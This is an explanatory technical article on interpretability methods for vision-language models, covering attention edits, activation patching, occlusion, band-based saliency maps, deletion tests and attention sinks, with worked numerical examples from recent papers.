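# Changing a vision-language model's answer by editing its attention to image patches

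## How image patches reach an answer and what an attention edit changes

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Most join an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of vectors, to a language model, which processes those vectors in one sequence with the words of the user's question. The language model moves information along that sequence by attention. Each position gives a numerical weight to every position it can read and copies more from those with larger weights.

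An attention edit changes these attention weights while the model runs, without changing its trained parameters. A researcher might stop the answer from drawing on one corner of a photograph, or move weight from one object to another, and then check whether the answer changes. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does. These experiments help establish which part of an image an answer depended on, and some of them correct wrong answers. They are also relevant to security, because an attacker may alter an image to attract the model's attention.

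### From pixels to image tokens

Suppose we give Qwen3-VL-8B a street photograph, 1,024 pixels on each side, and ask it, "What colour is the bus?" The model comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and has public weights. Many attention-editing experiments use it or other models in its family.

The model divides the photograph into 64 rows and 64 columns of image patches, 4,096 in all, each 16 by 16 pixels. The image encoder, a network that combines information across patches, produces a feature vector for each patch. A small two-layer network then compresses each 2 by 2 block of feature vectors into one vector, called an image token, with the width that the language model uses (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The photograph yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 image tokens, each representing a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

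To edit attention to the bus, a researcher has to know which tokens belong to it. *Look Before You Reason* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts the edges of a box from pixels to grid units, then rounds the left and top edges down and the right and bottom edges up. If the bus spans pixels 300 to 500 across and 600 to 700 down, it falls on columns 9 to 15 and rows 18 to 21, counting from zero. That makes 28 tokens, whose squares cover about 43% more area than the box. A token on the bus can also carry information from outside the box, because patches exchange information inside the encoder. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) includes this caution about its own region edits.

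Other models build their image tokens differently. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified has no separate image encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), it merges raw patches in groups of 3 by 3, so that each token covers 48 by 48 pixels, and projects them straight into the language model. Qwen3-VL keeps the encoder. It passes image tokens to the language model's input, then adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to those tokens' vectors at the language model's first three layers. This design, called DeepStack, complicates deleting an image token.

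### What an attention head computes

The language model receives the standing instructions, then the image tokens, then the question. Each token has a vector, in Qwen3-VL-8B a list of 4,096 numbers, and each of the model's 36 layers updates that vector by adding to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, write the update from layer $l$ to the next as

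$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \Delta x^{l}_{\text{attn}} + \Delta x^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

The last term comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The middle term comes from attention, the only component that moves information between tokens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its method on this fact.

Each layer divides its attention among parallel units called heads. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 per layer and 1,152 altogether. A head works with three short vectors for each token, all computed from the residual stream. The query $q$ encodes what a reading token is after, the key $k$ encodes what a token has to offer, and the value $v$ is the content that the head copies if it reads that token. For a reading token $i$ and a token $j$ that it may read, the head computes a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function,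 and adds up the values in proportion:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in this model. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 for each reading token, so a head can give more weight to one token only by giving less to others. In the street photograph, some head at the word "bus" might produce a query that matches the keys of the 28 bus tokens, and their values would then add information about the bus to that word's vector.

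A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image usually comes before the question, so image tokens usually cannot use the question. In Google's Gemma 3, tokens within an image attend to each other in both directions, but *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms that they still cannot attend to a question that follows. When the question is about a bus, the model therefore has to use the text tokens to pick out the bus.

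In *Just MLPs*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two roles for image tokens. They supply keys and values to the text tokens, and they also send queries of their own and receive updates at every layer. The image tokens that the text reads at layer 20 therefore differ from the encoder's output. To measure how much the model depends on this reading, Lei and colleagues blocked text tokens from reading image tokens in every layer of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMStar fell from 64.9% to 25.6%, close to guessing.

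Some newer models have a second channel for image information. Qwen3.5-4B, which Lei and colleagues also tested, mixes ordinary attention layers with layers that write information into a recurrent state, a running summary of the sequence. Editing the attention weights does not remove image information from that state.

### Processing the prompt and writing the answer

The model runs the whole prompt through its layers before it writes anything. Each layer stores the keys and values of every prompt token in the key-value cache. The model then writes one token at a time, reading the cache and adding each new token's keys and values to it.

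The boundary between these phases is easy to misplace because the model produces the first answer token from the last token of the prompt, which is usually part of a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model uses that token's final vector to score each entry in its vocabulary, then outputs a word such as "red". An edit that starts only after the first answer token is written is therefore too late to change a one-word answer. For the same reason, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, count the marker on the answer side when they cut access to the image.

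The bus's colour can reach the last prompt token directly from the image tokens that show the bus, or through the question, if the word "bus" attends to the image and the last token then attends to "bus". *CAR* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image tokens, describes the route through the question as the normal one. The timing of an edit therefore matters as much as its size. Biasing attention while the model processes the prompt changes the question tokens' vectors, and so their cached keys and values. If the bias is applied only while the model generates its answer, those cached entries stay the same and keep any information the question tokens have already taken from the image.

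### Blocking, biasing and rescaling

Suppose one head at the last prompt token can attend to only three tokens: patch A with a score of 2, patch B with a score of 1, and a text token with a score of 3. The top row of the table shows the softmax weights, and the other rows show how four edits change them.

| Edit | Patch A | Patch B | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Block A | 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
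| Subtract 1 from A's score, add 1 to B's | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Subtract 10 from A's score, add 10 to B's | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| Multiply both patches' weights by 1.5 and renormalise | 0.314 | 0.116 | 0.570 |

Blocking, or attention knockout, sets a token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token gets no weight and the other tokens divide its share in proportion to the weights they already had. In the example, most of A's weight goes to the text and little goes to B, so removing one patch does not simply shift the head's attention to the next patch. Osaka and colleagues block attention from chosen reading tokens to all image tokens in every head, and keep the states the model has already computed. A knockout can also be as narrow as one head and one token.

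A bias adds a finite number to a token's score. Adding $\delta$ multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by $e^{\delta}$ and, if the other scores don't change, multiplies its odds against the other tokens by the same factor. *MORE* (2026), a paper on image generation that also uses a bias, notes that a finite bias leaves every token with some weight, whereas a mask of minus infinity gives the masked token none. *RAVE* (2026) adds a separate bias for each pair of reading token and image token, which shifts weight among the patches as well as between image and text.

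Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, add $\delta$ to the scores of a target region's image tokens and subtract it from those of all other image tokens, both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes. With $\delta = 1$ in the example, the two patches swap weights and the text keeps its weight of 0.665, but only because the scores of A and B happen to be exactly one point apart. With $\delta = 10$, the text's weight drops to about 0.0003 although its score is unchanged. Gandikota and Bau set $\delta$ to infinity and describe attention to text as untouched. This is true of the scores, but if the edit runs as written, the softmax removes nearly all the weight from text in the edited heads. They edit 100 of the 1,152 heads, chosen because their attention follows the region that the model is describing, and the other heads attend to text as before. When they edited all the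 heads, the output became junk, and the loss of attention to text may well be part of the reason.

Rescaling changes the attention weights after the softmax. Multiplying both patches' weights by 1.5 raises the sum of all the weights to 1.167, so the researcher divides every weight by that total to bring the sum back to 1. The image's total weight rises from 0.335 to 0.430, the text's falls by the same amount, and A still has 2.7 times the weight of B. If the head was attending mostly to the wrong patch, this edit makes it attend to that patch more. Adding a bias of log 1.5, about 0.41, to both patches' scores before the softmax gives identical weights. A researcher who wants to leave the text's weight unchanged can instead redistribute the image's weight between the two patches. Moving all of it to B would give B 0.335 and leave the text at 0.665.

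A neighbouring method leaves the weights alone and scales the values. Chen and colleagues multiply the cached values of a chosen region by a factor $\gamma$, which changes the head's output to

$$o' = o + (\gamma - 1)\sum_{j \in \text{region}} a_j v_j$$

Scaling the value vectors of the chosen tokens has the same effect as rescaling their attention weights without renormalising: the region contributes more, and the other tokens contribute as much as before. A token with almost no weight still has almost no influence, so the method amplifies only what the head already attends to. Scaling the keys would be riskier because it makes positive scores larger and negative scores more negative, so some of the chosen tokens would lose weight.

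All these edits act on particular heads in particular layers. The altered output then enters the residual stream and changes the queries, keys and values of later layers.

### Activation patching

Blocking a connection shows that it mattered but shows little about what passed through it. Researchers can learn more with activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, a source and a target, and copy an internal state from the source run into the same kind of place in the target run. If the target's answer changes, the copied state carried something the answer depends on, and well-chosen inputs reveal what it was.

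In the design of Gandikota and colleagues, each image is a strip of panels, and each panel contains a shape with a letter inside. For example, the target question asks for the letter in the star, which is in panel 2 of the target image, and the source question asks for the letter in the heart, which is in panel 4 of the source image. If what is patched into the target run carries the finished answer, the model outputs the source's letter. If it carries a location, "panel 4", the model outputs the letter in panel 4 of the target image. If it carries only the request for a heart, the model finds the heart in the target image and outputs that letter. If it carries the layout of the source image, the model looks for the star in the panel where the source image had it. The letters in all these places differ, so the output letter shows which kind of information was patched in.

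The patch can replace a token's entire residual vector at one layer, the output of a feed-forward network, or the output of one head. Within a head, replacing the query or the keys changes how strongly they match and therefore the attention weights, while replacing the values changes only the information the head passes on. Osaka and colleagues patch on a larger scale. They replace the cached keys and values of the whole image, in every layer, with those of a donor image in which some objects have a different colour, which changes the correct count. If the answer moves to the donor's count, the model has responded to the new content, because disruption alone would not favour that number.

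### Changing pixels and zeroing tokens

Removing the bus by painting a grey rectangle over it changes the picture that the model encodes. The rectangle affects the features of neighbouring patches and reaches the language model as visible content, a grey box in a street. An attention edit leaves the image and its encoded features unchanged and changes only which tokens attend to which patches. In the web demonstration by Gandikota and Bau, moving the cursor over a comic strip redirects ten attention heads of a small model, which changes the text while the image, prompt and trained weights stay the same.

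A different edit sets an image token to zero at the language model's input but keeps its place in the sequence. In the simplest case, a zero vector produces a zero key and hence a score of 0, not minus infinity, so patch A in the example would keep a weight of 0.042. In later layers, attention adds information from neighbouring tokens to the zeroed token, and Qwen3-VL also feeds in the encoder's features again at the first three layers.

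Du and colleagues gave the input and the later entry points different versions of a photograph, with one object recoloured in only one of them, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later entry points received the new colour, and 5% when only the input did. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, changing the colour only at the input changed 65% to 74% of answers, while changing it only at the later entry points changed none. Yet on questions about object attributes, the DeepStack model still scored at least 76.05% with either entry set to zero, against 79.50% with both intact. Someone who zeroed the input tokens and saw that small drop might conclude that the model hardly needs the image, when it was still receiving the image through the later entry points.

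### Controls

Any sufficiently disruptive change to a network will alter some answers, so an experiment has to show that editing attention in the chosen heads and image region has a larger effect than a comparable edit in other heads or regions.

The usual control for claims about heads is to make the same edit on an equal number of random heads. Gandikota and colleagues draw the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, because layers differ in how much they affect the answer. To avoid picking heads that succeed by luck, they rank heads on 200 pairs of runs, use another 100 to choose how many to edit, and report results on 500 pairs not used for either choice. Random heads can score well above zero, so a selected set should be credited only with its improvement over them. When Gandikota and Bau directed attention to an object in a photograph and asked what was there, the model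 named the right category in 25.9% of cases even though the edited heads were outside the selected set.

Testing whether a particular region matters requires comparing it with a random region that has the same number of tokens. If blocking 28 arbitrary tokens changes the answer as often as blocking the 28 bus tokens, the experiment gives no evidence that the bus region matters more than any other. It is also useful to ask about a different object under the same edit, as Du and colleagues do, to check whether the edit has simply made the model more likely to answer "blue". They also copy an image's own features back into its run. This should change nothing, so any change in the output would reveal a fault in the code.

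Unchanged accuracy after an attention edit does not show that the model ignored the image. As Osaka and colleagues note, accuracy can stay level while some answers become correct and others become wrong, and another pathway may make up for the one that the edit cut. A small sample can also miss real changes. If no answer changes in 100 independent cases, the exact 95% confidence interval still allows a true rate of changed answers of up to 3.6%.

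### Internal access and image access

Everything described so far, apart from painting over pixels, requires internal access, meaning the ability to read or change a model's weights or intermediate states. In practice, that means using a model with public weights or working inside the company that runs it. Even with this access, fast attention code does not normally expose the attention weights, so Gandikota and Bau use a slower version, called eager attention, that does. Chen and colleagues chose to scale values partly because that works with the fast code, while a bias on the scores would have needed a different implementation.

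A customer of a hosted model cannot block an attention head or add to an attention score. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide, users send a picture as a web address, encoded data or the identifier of an uploaded file, together with text, and receive the model's output. But they can choose every pixel, and the pixels determine the image tokens' keys and values. A user can therefore alter an image to try to shift the attention weights in a certain direction, while the model still computes attention in the ordinary way.

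An attacker has less exact control than a researcher, who can add a bias to set the ratio of attention between two tokens to any value. The attacker's pixel changes must still have an effect after the encoder processes the image, and that effect then depends on the question's queries, in attention heads the attacker may never have seen. The service may also resize the picture first. Some OpenAI models divide an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, up to a fixed budget. With a budget of 1,536 patches, a picture of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels is shrunk to 1,056 by 1,408 before it is divided, so a pattern that lined up with the patches in the original file no longer does.

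## Finding the patches an answer depends on

In the street photograph, the researcher used a box around the bus to choose which tokens to edit. The box shows where the bus is, but the model may have got the colour from elsewhere in the image, such as a reflection in a shop window, or from a learned association between city buses and red. A researcher therefore needs to measure how much each patch contributed to the answer before editing the model's attention.

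Changing what the model can see or read, and recording what happens to its output, is a safer way to find the patches an answer depends on than trusting a plausible heat map. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) found that maps built from the similarity between patch vectors and word vectors are fragile and often misleading. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights do any better.

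### Turning down attention to one token

An early method of this kind for models that write text is AtMan. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, multiply one token's attention scores by $1-f$ before the softmax, in every head of every layer. They set $f$ to 0.9, so a tenth of each score remains. They then measure how much harder it has become for the model to produce a chosen target word:

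$$\text{influence}(i) = L_{-i} - L$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target, and $L_{-i}$ is the loss with token $i$ turned down. In a text example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The unedited model has a loss of 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Turning down "burgers" gives the highest score of any word, 14.2, and lowers the probability of "fries" to below one in a million.

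This works less well on images, because neighbouring patches often carry the same information. If 28 tokens show a red bus, turning down one leaves 27 others. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore turn down similar tokens together. They compare token vectors at the language model's input by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. They then multiply the scores of every token whose similarity $s$ to the chosen token is at least 0.7 by $1 - 0.9s$. The chosen token keeps a tenth of its score, a token with similarity 0.8 keeps 28%, and a token below the threshold keeps all of it. Without this grouping, the maps often marked only a spot at the object's edge. But grouping is also likely to turn down a second bus that looks much like the first, and the resulting score then can't show which bus the model used.

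Deiseroth and colleagues tested the method on 27,871 photographs with MAGMA, a model with 6 billion parameters that represents an image as 144 tokens. On average, 65.5% of a map's total score fell inside the human-drawn outline of the named object, compared with 60.5% for the best gradient-based method they tested. The outlines covered 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would have reached about 56%. The margin is modest. The outlines also record only where the object is, and the model may have relied on other parts of the image.

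Another problem with multiplying scores is that it suppresses a token only if its score is positive. In the three-token example from the previous section, patch A's score would fall from 2 to 0.2 and its weight from 0.245 to 0.051. But a score of −2 would rise to −0.2, and the token's unnormalised weight would grow sixfold. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding a negative bias to the scores, which avoids this problem. It slightly improved the maps made one token at a time and slightly worsened the grouped ones. Masking tokens completely gave worse maps than partly suppressing them. The maps were also worse when only one layer was edited.

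### Covering one cell at a time

Occlusion needs only the image and the probability of the answer, whereas AtMan needs access to the model's internals. The researcher covers one part of the image, asks the question again and records how far the probability of the original answer falls, then repeats this for other parts of the image.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) applies this to multiple-choice questions with diagrams. A black square of 56 by 56 pixels moves across the image in steps of 28 pixels, and the score of each position is

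$$S = \log p(a \mid \text{image}) - \log p(a \mid \text{image with the square})$$

where $a$ is the option that the model chose. A positive score means that the covered region supported the answer. A negative score means that the model became more confident once the region was hidden, as might happen if the square covers a distracting label. Steps this small are expensive. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need more than 1,200 positions, each with its own run of the model.

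Occlusion takes fewer runs with a coarser grid. An 8-by-8 grid needs 64, plus one on the intact image. Each cell of the street photograph then measures 128 by 128 pixels, or 16 image tokens, and the bus falls across four cells. No single cell hides more than 35% of the bus. Whichever cell the researcher covers, the model can still read the colour from the rest of the bus, so all 64 scores may be close to zero even if the answer depends entirely on the bus.

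### Necessary and sufficient regions

Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary: does the answer change when the region disappears and everything else stays? One can also ask whether a region is sufficient: does the answer survive when the region stays and everything else disappears? Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both formally. If $F$ is the model's answer, $x$ the image, $x_S$ the image with only region $S$ visible, and $x_{\setminus S}$ the image with only $S$ covered, then

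$$S \text{ is sufficient if } F(x_S) = F(x), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } F(x_{\setminus S}) \neq F(x)$$

They also require $S$ to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient. If the model gives the same answer when the whole image is covered, the smallest sufficient region is empty.

A patch can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or the reverse. If a street's name appears on two signs, the model can read it from either one, so neither sign is necessary. If the question is whether the bus is taller than the van beside it, the model needs to see both vehicles, so neither is sufficient alone. A low occlusion score can therefore mean either that the patch is irrelevant or that another patch carries the same information.

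Redundancy of this kind is common in image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a search of 5,000 photographs, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid, for regions that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. In about 80% of the photographs, a region of no more than a fifth of the pixels was enough, and many photographs had several such regions. Kelly and Chockler found smaller regions, about 4% of the image on average, but they required only that the classifier give the same label. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier gave the right label with a confidence of 0.04 from the sufficient pixels alone, compared with 0.60 from the whole picture. When they also required a region to be necessary and to match the original confidence, it took up about 53% of the image.

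A region that is enough to produce an answer on its own can stop producing it when more of the image is restored. For example, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird produced the label "ladybug", but adding a few more of the photograph's pixels changed the label to a young newt. The complete photograph gave "ladybug" again. A patch's influence therefore depends on which other patches are visible when a researcher measures it.

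In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adjust a map of pixel scores until removing the highest-scoring pixels makes the answer improbable and restoring those pixels to a fully blurred image makes it probable again. For a long answer, they measure only the words that depend on the image. Once a model has written "Leon", it can complete "Leonardo da Vinci" without using the image, so including the rest of the name would make the measurement less sensitive to the image. The search uses gradients, so it requires access to the model's internals.

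### Showing the model one band at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026) measures sufficiency without access to the model's internals, using a quarter of the computation that occlusion needs. The researcher cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and shows the model each band on its own, with no label giving its position. For each band, the researcher asks whether the queried object is present and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. For a question such as "What colour is the bus?", the prompt contains the question itself instead of an object's name.

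The method uses the scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ that the model gives to the two words at the start of its reply, and converts them into a probability for each band. The score of a cell is the probability for its row multiplied by the probability for its column:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p^{\text{row}}_i \times p^{\text{col}}_j$$

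An 8 by 8 map takes 8 + 8 = 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. For Qwen3-VL-4B on one A100 graphics processor, each map took 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.80 seconds for occlusion.

Take a 3 by 3 grid and a photograph with a bus at the right-hand side, halfway down. Suppose the model gives "yes" the probabilities shown beside the rows and above the columns. Six runs then fill nine cells:

| | Left: 0.10 | Centre: 0.20 | Right: 0.95 |
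|---|---|---|---|
| **Top: 0.05** | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| **Middle: 0.90** | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.855 |
| **Bottom: 0.10** | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.095 |

Only the cell where both bands produced a confident "yes" has a high score. We can also estimate the bus's location from the map by subtracting the smallest score from every cell, then averaging the cell centres, weighted by the remaining scores. This gives a point 73% of the way across the image and 52% of the way down. The centre of the bus's cell is 83% of the way across, but the weak scores in other cells pull the average left.

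Now suppose there are two buses, one in the top left corner and one in the bottom right. The top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all score 0.90, and the middle bands score 0.05. The product is 0.81 in all four corners, although two of them are empty. Two buses in the other pair of corners would produce the same map. The weighted average lands at the centre of the image, where there is no bus. *AnswerMap* acknowledges the false peaks, which follow from the formula because the row and column answers do not record which row goes with which column. Four more runs, each showing the model one corner cell, would probably identify the corners that contain buses.

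The width of the bands matters too. On 296 test images, the map's value where the model itself pointed was 1.46 standard deviations above the map's average with 6 bands each way, 1.14 with 8, and only 0.22 with 40. Thin strips contain too little context for the model to recognise anything. An alternative is to make one map with 3 bands each way and another with 5, stretch them to the same size and multiply them. This again takes 16 runs. Because the boundaries of the two grids fall in different places, the product has seven distinct strips in each direction, all based on bands wide enough for the model to recognise things in. The product is still a row profile times a column profile, so it can't remove the false peaks.

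The method also works through a hosted service that returns the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *AnswerMap* includes maps made this way from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In one example, with two trucks at the same height in the picture, the 8 by 8 map covered both. A map combining several grids, which took 58 calls, covered only the truck with the number given in the query.

### Agreement with the model's own pointing

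One way to check such a map is to ask the model to point at the queried thing and see whether the map is high at that spot. AUC measures this as the probability that the map scores the cell the model pointed to above a randomly chosen cell, with 0.5 being chance.

*AnswerMap* reports this test for Qwen3-VL-4B on 800 descriptions of objects in photographs from the RefCOCOg collection. The combined 3-and-5 map scored 0.853, the 8 by 8 band map 0.824, occlusion 0.649 and attention 0.380. The combined map also scored 0.840 on 800 descriptions that mention only appearance and 0.845 on 334 descriptions of anomalies. Two controls kept the model's point fixed and changed the picture used to compute the map. A blank picture gave 0.500 and another example's picture gave 0.475, so the wording of the query alone does not reveal the location.

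The attention figure comes from layer 15, the best of the model's 36 layers in a sweep over 200 of the examples. The last layer scored higher on this measure, 0.464, so the sweep must have used a different criterion, probably how well the map's average position follows the model's point. The 4B model's low score reflects image tokens that attract attention whatever the question is, and does not show that every attention map points the wrong way. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention at its best layer reached 0.634, well above chance but far below the band map's 0.823.

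The test also favours the band map somewhat, because asking whether a strip contains a truck is close to asking where the truck is. If a model points well, asking it directly is a better way to find an object. Qwen3-VL-4B's own point fell inside the correct box for 94.5% of the RefCOCOg descriptions, while the location computed from the band map did so for 67.5%. The map did better for Lingshu-7B, a medical model that often failed to produce readable coordinates, with 57.7% against 46.7% for the model's own point.

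### Deleting the region

Agreement about where the bus is doesn't show that the answer depended on that part of the image. *AnswerMap* tests this by taking questions the model answers correctly, painting the 8 highest-scoring of the image's 64 cells grey, asking again and recording the flip rate. The questions came from 400 examples in TextVQA, where the answer is usually text in the photograph, and 800 in GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. Every method removed the same share of the image, 12.5%.

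| Source of the deleted region | Runs per map | Pointing AUC, RefCOCOg | Flip rate, TextVQA | Flip rate, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band map, 8 by 8 | 16 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion, 8 by 8 | 65 | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradients traced back through attention | 1 | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 1 | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | none | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

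The random region sometimes covers the evidence by chance. When it had to avoid every region the other methods chose, the TextVQA flip rate fell to 3.3%. The band map beats a uniformly random region by 45 points on TextVQA and 18 on GQA. Attention does worse than random on GQA.

The band map's lead over occlusion in this test is small, and it nearly disappears in other models. On TextVQA the two scored 51.1% and 50.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8% and 45.0% in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and 50.4% and 50.0% in InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family. With at most 400 questions, those gaps are about three answers or fewer. The band map finds regions that matter about as much as those occlusion finds, and it needs only a quarter as many runs.

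Deleting the map's region left nearly half of the TextVQA answers and more than three quarters of the GQA answers unchanged. Some of these questions didn't need the image, so *AnswerMap* also removes the whole image to identify them. Among TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could not answer without the image, deleting the map's region changed 57.4% of answers. For the other 42.6%, enough evidence remained outside the deleted cells, either because the map missed some of it or because the image contained it more than once. The map's maximum did not predict which questions needed the image (AUC 0.49, about chance). The model can recognise a bus in a strip and still answer the original question from general knowledge.

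The peak was more useful for catching false claims. On POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the picture, the model said "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The map's peak separated correct from false claims with an AUC of 0.833. Deleting the map's region reversed 41.0% of the correct claims and 69.5% of the false ones, while deleting a random region reversed 1.4% and 11.2%. *AnswerMap* describes a false claim as anchored nowhere in the image, but the 69.5% reversal rate suggests that many came from something specific, perhaps a similar-looking object. False claims were also easier to reverse in general, since even random deletions reversed them more often.

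The map can also direct the model to a detail. In a test on 500 TextVQA questions, adding a close-up of the highest-scoring region to the full picture corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers but made about 4% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, a net gain of four questions. A random close-up lowered it to 89.0%.

### What grey and blurred fill do to the answer

Every deletion test replaces the region with something, and the replacement may change the answer too. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave ResNet-50, an image classifier, photographs with some squares blacked out. With half of the squares black, its labels shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which describe the pattern of squares better than the photograph. Blacking out the least relevant squares first still changed the labels quickly.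 Explanations built with eight different fill colours agreed with each other hardly more than random ones would.

The problem largely disappeared when Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, a classifier that works on patches, and dropped patches from its input instead of painting them. Painting patches black can still mislead such a model. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a vision transformer labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Dropping image tokens in a vision-language model is a less clean solution if the encoder has already mixed the patches' information, as Lan, Walter and colleagues note in *Seeing without Looking* (2026).

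A fill can also leave information behind. Lan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B about objects that were present in POPE's photographs, and it said "yes" 93% of the time. When they blacked out only the object's pixels, which preserved its outline and surroundings, the model still said "yes" 75% of the time. Covering the whole rectangular box around the object lowered the figure to 44%. Using only the tighter mask would have greatly understated how much the object mattered. They also tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which shrank under the masks even where the answer stayed the same, an effect that a flip rate misses.

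Blur destroys small lettering but may leave a bus recognisably red. In the TextVQA test, the band map's flip rate was 54.0% with blur and 53.4% with grey, so the choice of fill hardly mattered. Those questions were about text, and the result may not hold for questions about colour.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven fills on an image classifier and finds that some common ones remove information poorly, which makes rankings of explanation methods unstable. A more realistic fill, such as a plausible background painted by an image generator, avoids crude rectangles but may restore what the researcher meant to remove. In one example, two different masks led to nearly the same reconstruction, and so to similar deletion scores.

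The most practical safeguard is to cover an irrelevant region of equal area with the same fill. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) does this for Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions where a known bounding box marks the evidence. Covering an irrelevant region lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with the intact images, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.3. Accuracy was 59.2% with the irrelevant region covered and 37.0% with the evidence covered, so the 22-point gap is mostly due to the missing evidence. The gap was widest, at 38.7 points, on V*, a set of questions about single small objects.

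Even this control can't rule out an effect that occurs only when the fill covers the relevant object. In the *AnswerMap* test, Qwen3-VL-4B answered some TextVQA questions correctly with the whole image removed. Painting only the map's region grey changed 22.0% of the answers to those questions, compared with 2.4% for a random region. Covering part of the image therefore misled the model on questions it could answer without the image. A likely explanation is that the model guesses from general knowledge when it has no image, but tries to read the text when it sees, for example, a street sign with a grey patch over the lettering.

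## Whether attention maps show the patches that matter

An attention map shades each image patch by the attention weight that its token receives while the model answers. Making one takes a single run of the model, whereas occlusion takes many. The researcher has to choose which layers, heads and attending tokens to average over, and different choices can produce very different maps. Researchers studying text-only models were the first to debate whether such maps explain a model's answer.

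In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared each word's attention weight with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to the word's vector would change the output, and with the effect of leaving the word out. The weights often correlated with neither of these other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights, and also searched for the most different set of weights that kept the output within a small margin of the original. They found very different weights that gave equivalent predictions. For example, a classifier might give "brilliant" the most weight in the film review "brilliant and moving performances by Tom and Peter Finch", yet still call the review positive with most of the weight on "and".

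Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In some respects larger weights had larger effects, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

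In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the first of these papers. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, then searched for new weights separately for each example. A real model computes its weights for every input with the same parameters, so it may be unable to produce the weights the search found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term, and they proposed four other tests of when it can serve as one.

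Their objection also matters for images. If the 28 bus tokens in the street photograph have similar value vectors, moving weight from one to another barely changes a head's output. Many different maps are then compatible with the same answer, but they all highlight the bus, and a map is misleading when it highlights something else.

### Visual attention sinks

One reason this happens is the visual attention sink, an image token that receives much attention although its content is irrelevant to the question. The term comes from *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary of that work in *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026), sinks receive this attention because of intrinsic properties of the token, probably very large activations in a few dimensions of its hidden state.

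An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when none are relevant. That weight has little effect on the head's output if the token's value vector is short. Suppose a head gives a corner token a weight of 0.40 and a bus token 0.05. If the corner token's value vector has length 0.1 and the bus token's has length 2, the corner token contributes a vector of length 0.04 and the bus token one of length 0.10. The attention map shows the corner eight times as bright as the bus, although the bus token contributes two and a half times as much.

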